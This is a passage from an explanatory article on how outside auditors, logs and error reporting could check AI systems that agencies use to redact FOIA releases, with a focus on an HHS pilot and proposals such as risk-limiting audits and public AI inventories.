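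In the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's earlier *Further Thoughts on FOIA's Future*, Baron was skeptical of the hype about generative AI in e-discovery unless it was backed by rigorous comparisons with other kinds of AI. An agency that wants to replace individual review with audits would need those comparisons first, because the audits would be the only way left to find mistakes.

### Who could check the system from outside

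According to the Brechner Freedom of Information Project, Ronald Capaldi has proposed regular audits of the algorithms that agencies use for FOIA and a requirement that agencies explain publicly how they use AI on requests. Capaldi also wants Congress or the courts to make clear that agencies can't use the trade secret exemption to hide a contractor's procedures. Without such a clarification, if someone asked for the pilot software's instructions or its threshold for marking a passage for withholding, Anata could object that they are trade secrets, and HHS might then withhold them.

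Alexander Howard, another former member of the FOIA Advisory Committee, argued in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *AI and FOIA* that agencies should publish inventories of their AI and update them every week. Where the public can't inspect a model, he wants "risk-limiting audits" of its results, open by default. Election officials conduct audits of that name by examining random ballots by hand until they have strong evidence that the reported winner won. For FOIA, auditors could read random pages until they were confident that the error rate was below a set limit. By the rule of three, they would need about 3,000 clean pages to show that fewer than one page in 1,000 exposes someone.

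An auditor can do this only with good records. *AI Meets FOIA Law* proposes that agencies be able to trace each step an AI system takes, so that people can find and correct its errors. Baron and Wilczek want agencies to require audit logs and explanations when they buy such systems. HHS keeps the Anata suite's detailed logs for only 18 months, so an audit would have to start within that time.

The auditor would also need to see the unredacted pages to judge the redactions, which rules out most journalists and academics. The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, and the FOIA mediator at the National Archives are both already responsible for reviewing how agencies comply with FOIA. Either of them, rather than HHS, could choose the sample of pages and publish error rates without revealing anyone's records.

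The Justice Department already asks agencies every year what technology they use for FOIA and how much time and money it saves. As a simpler option, the department could also ask how many protected passages the software missed and how many unprotected passages it wrongly marked, and require every agency to count these errors the same way.
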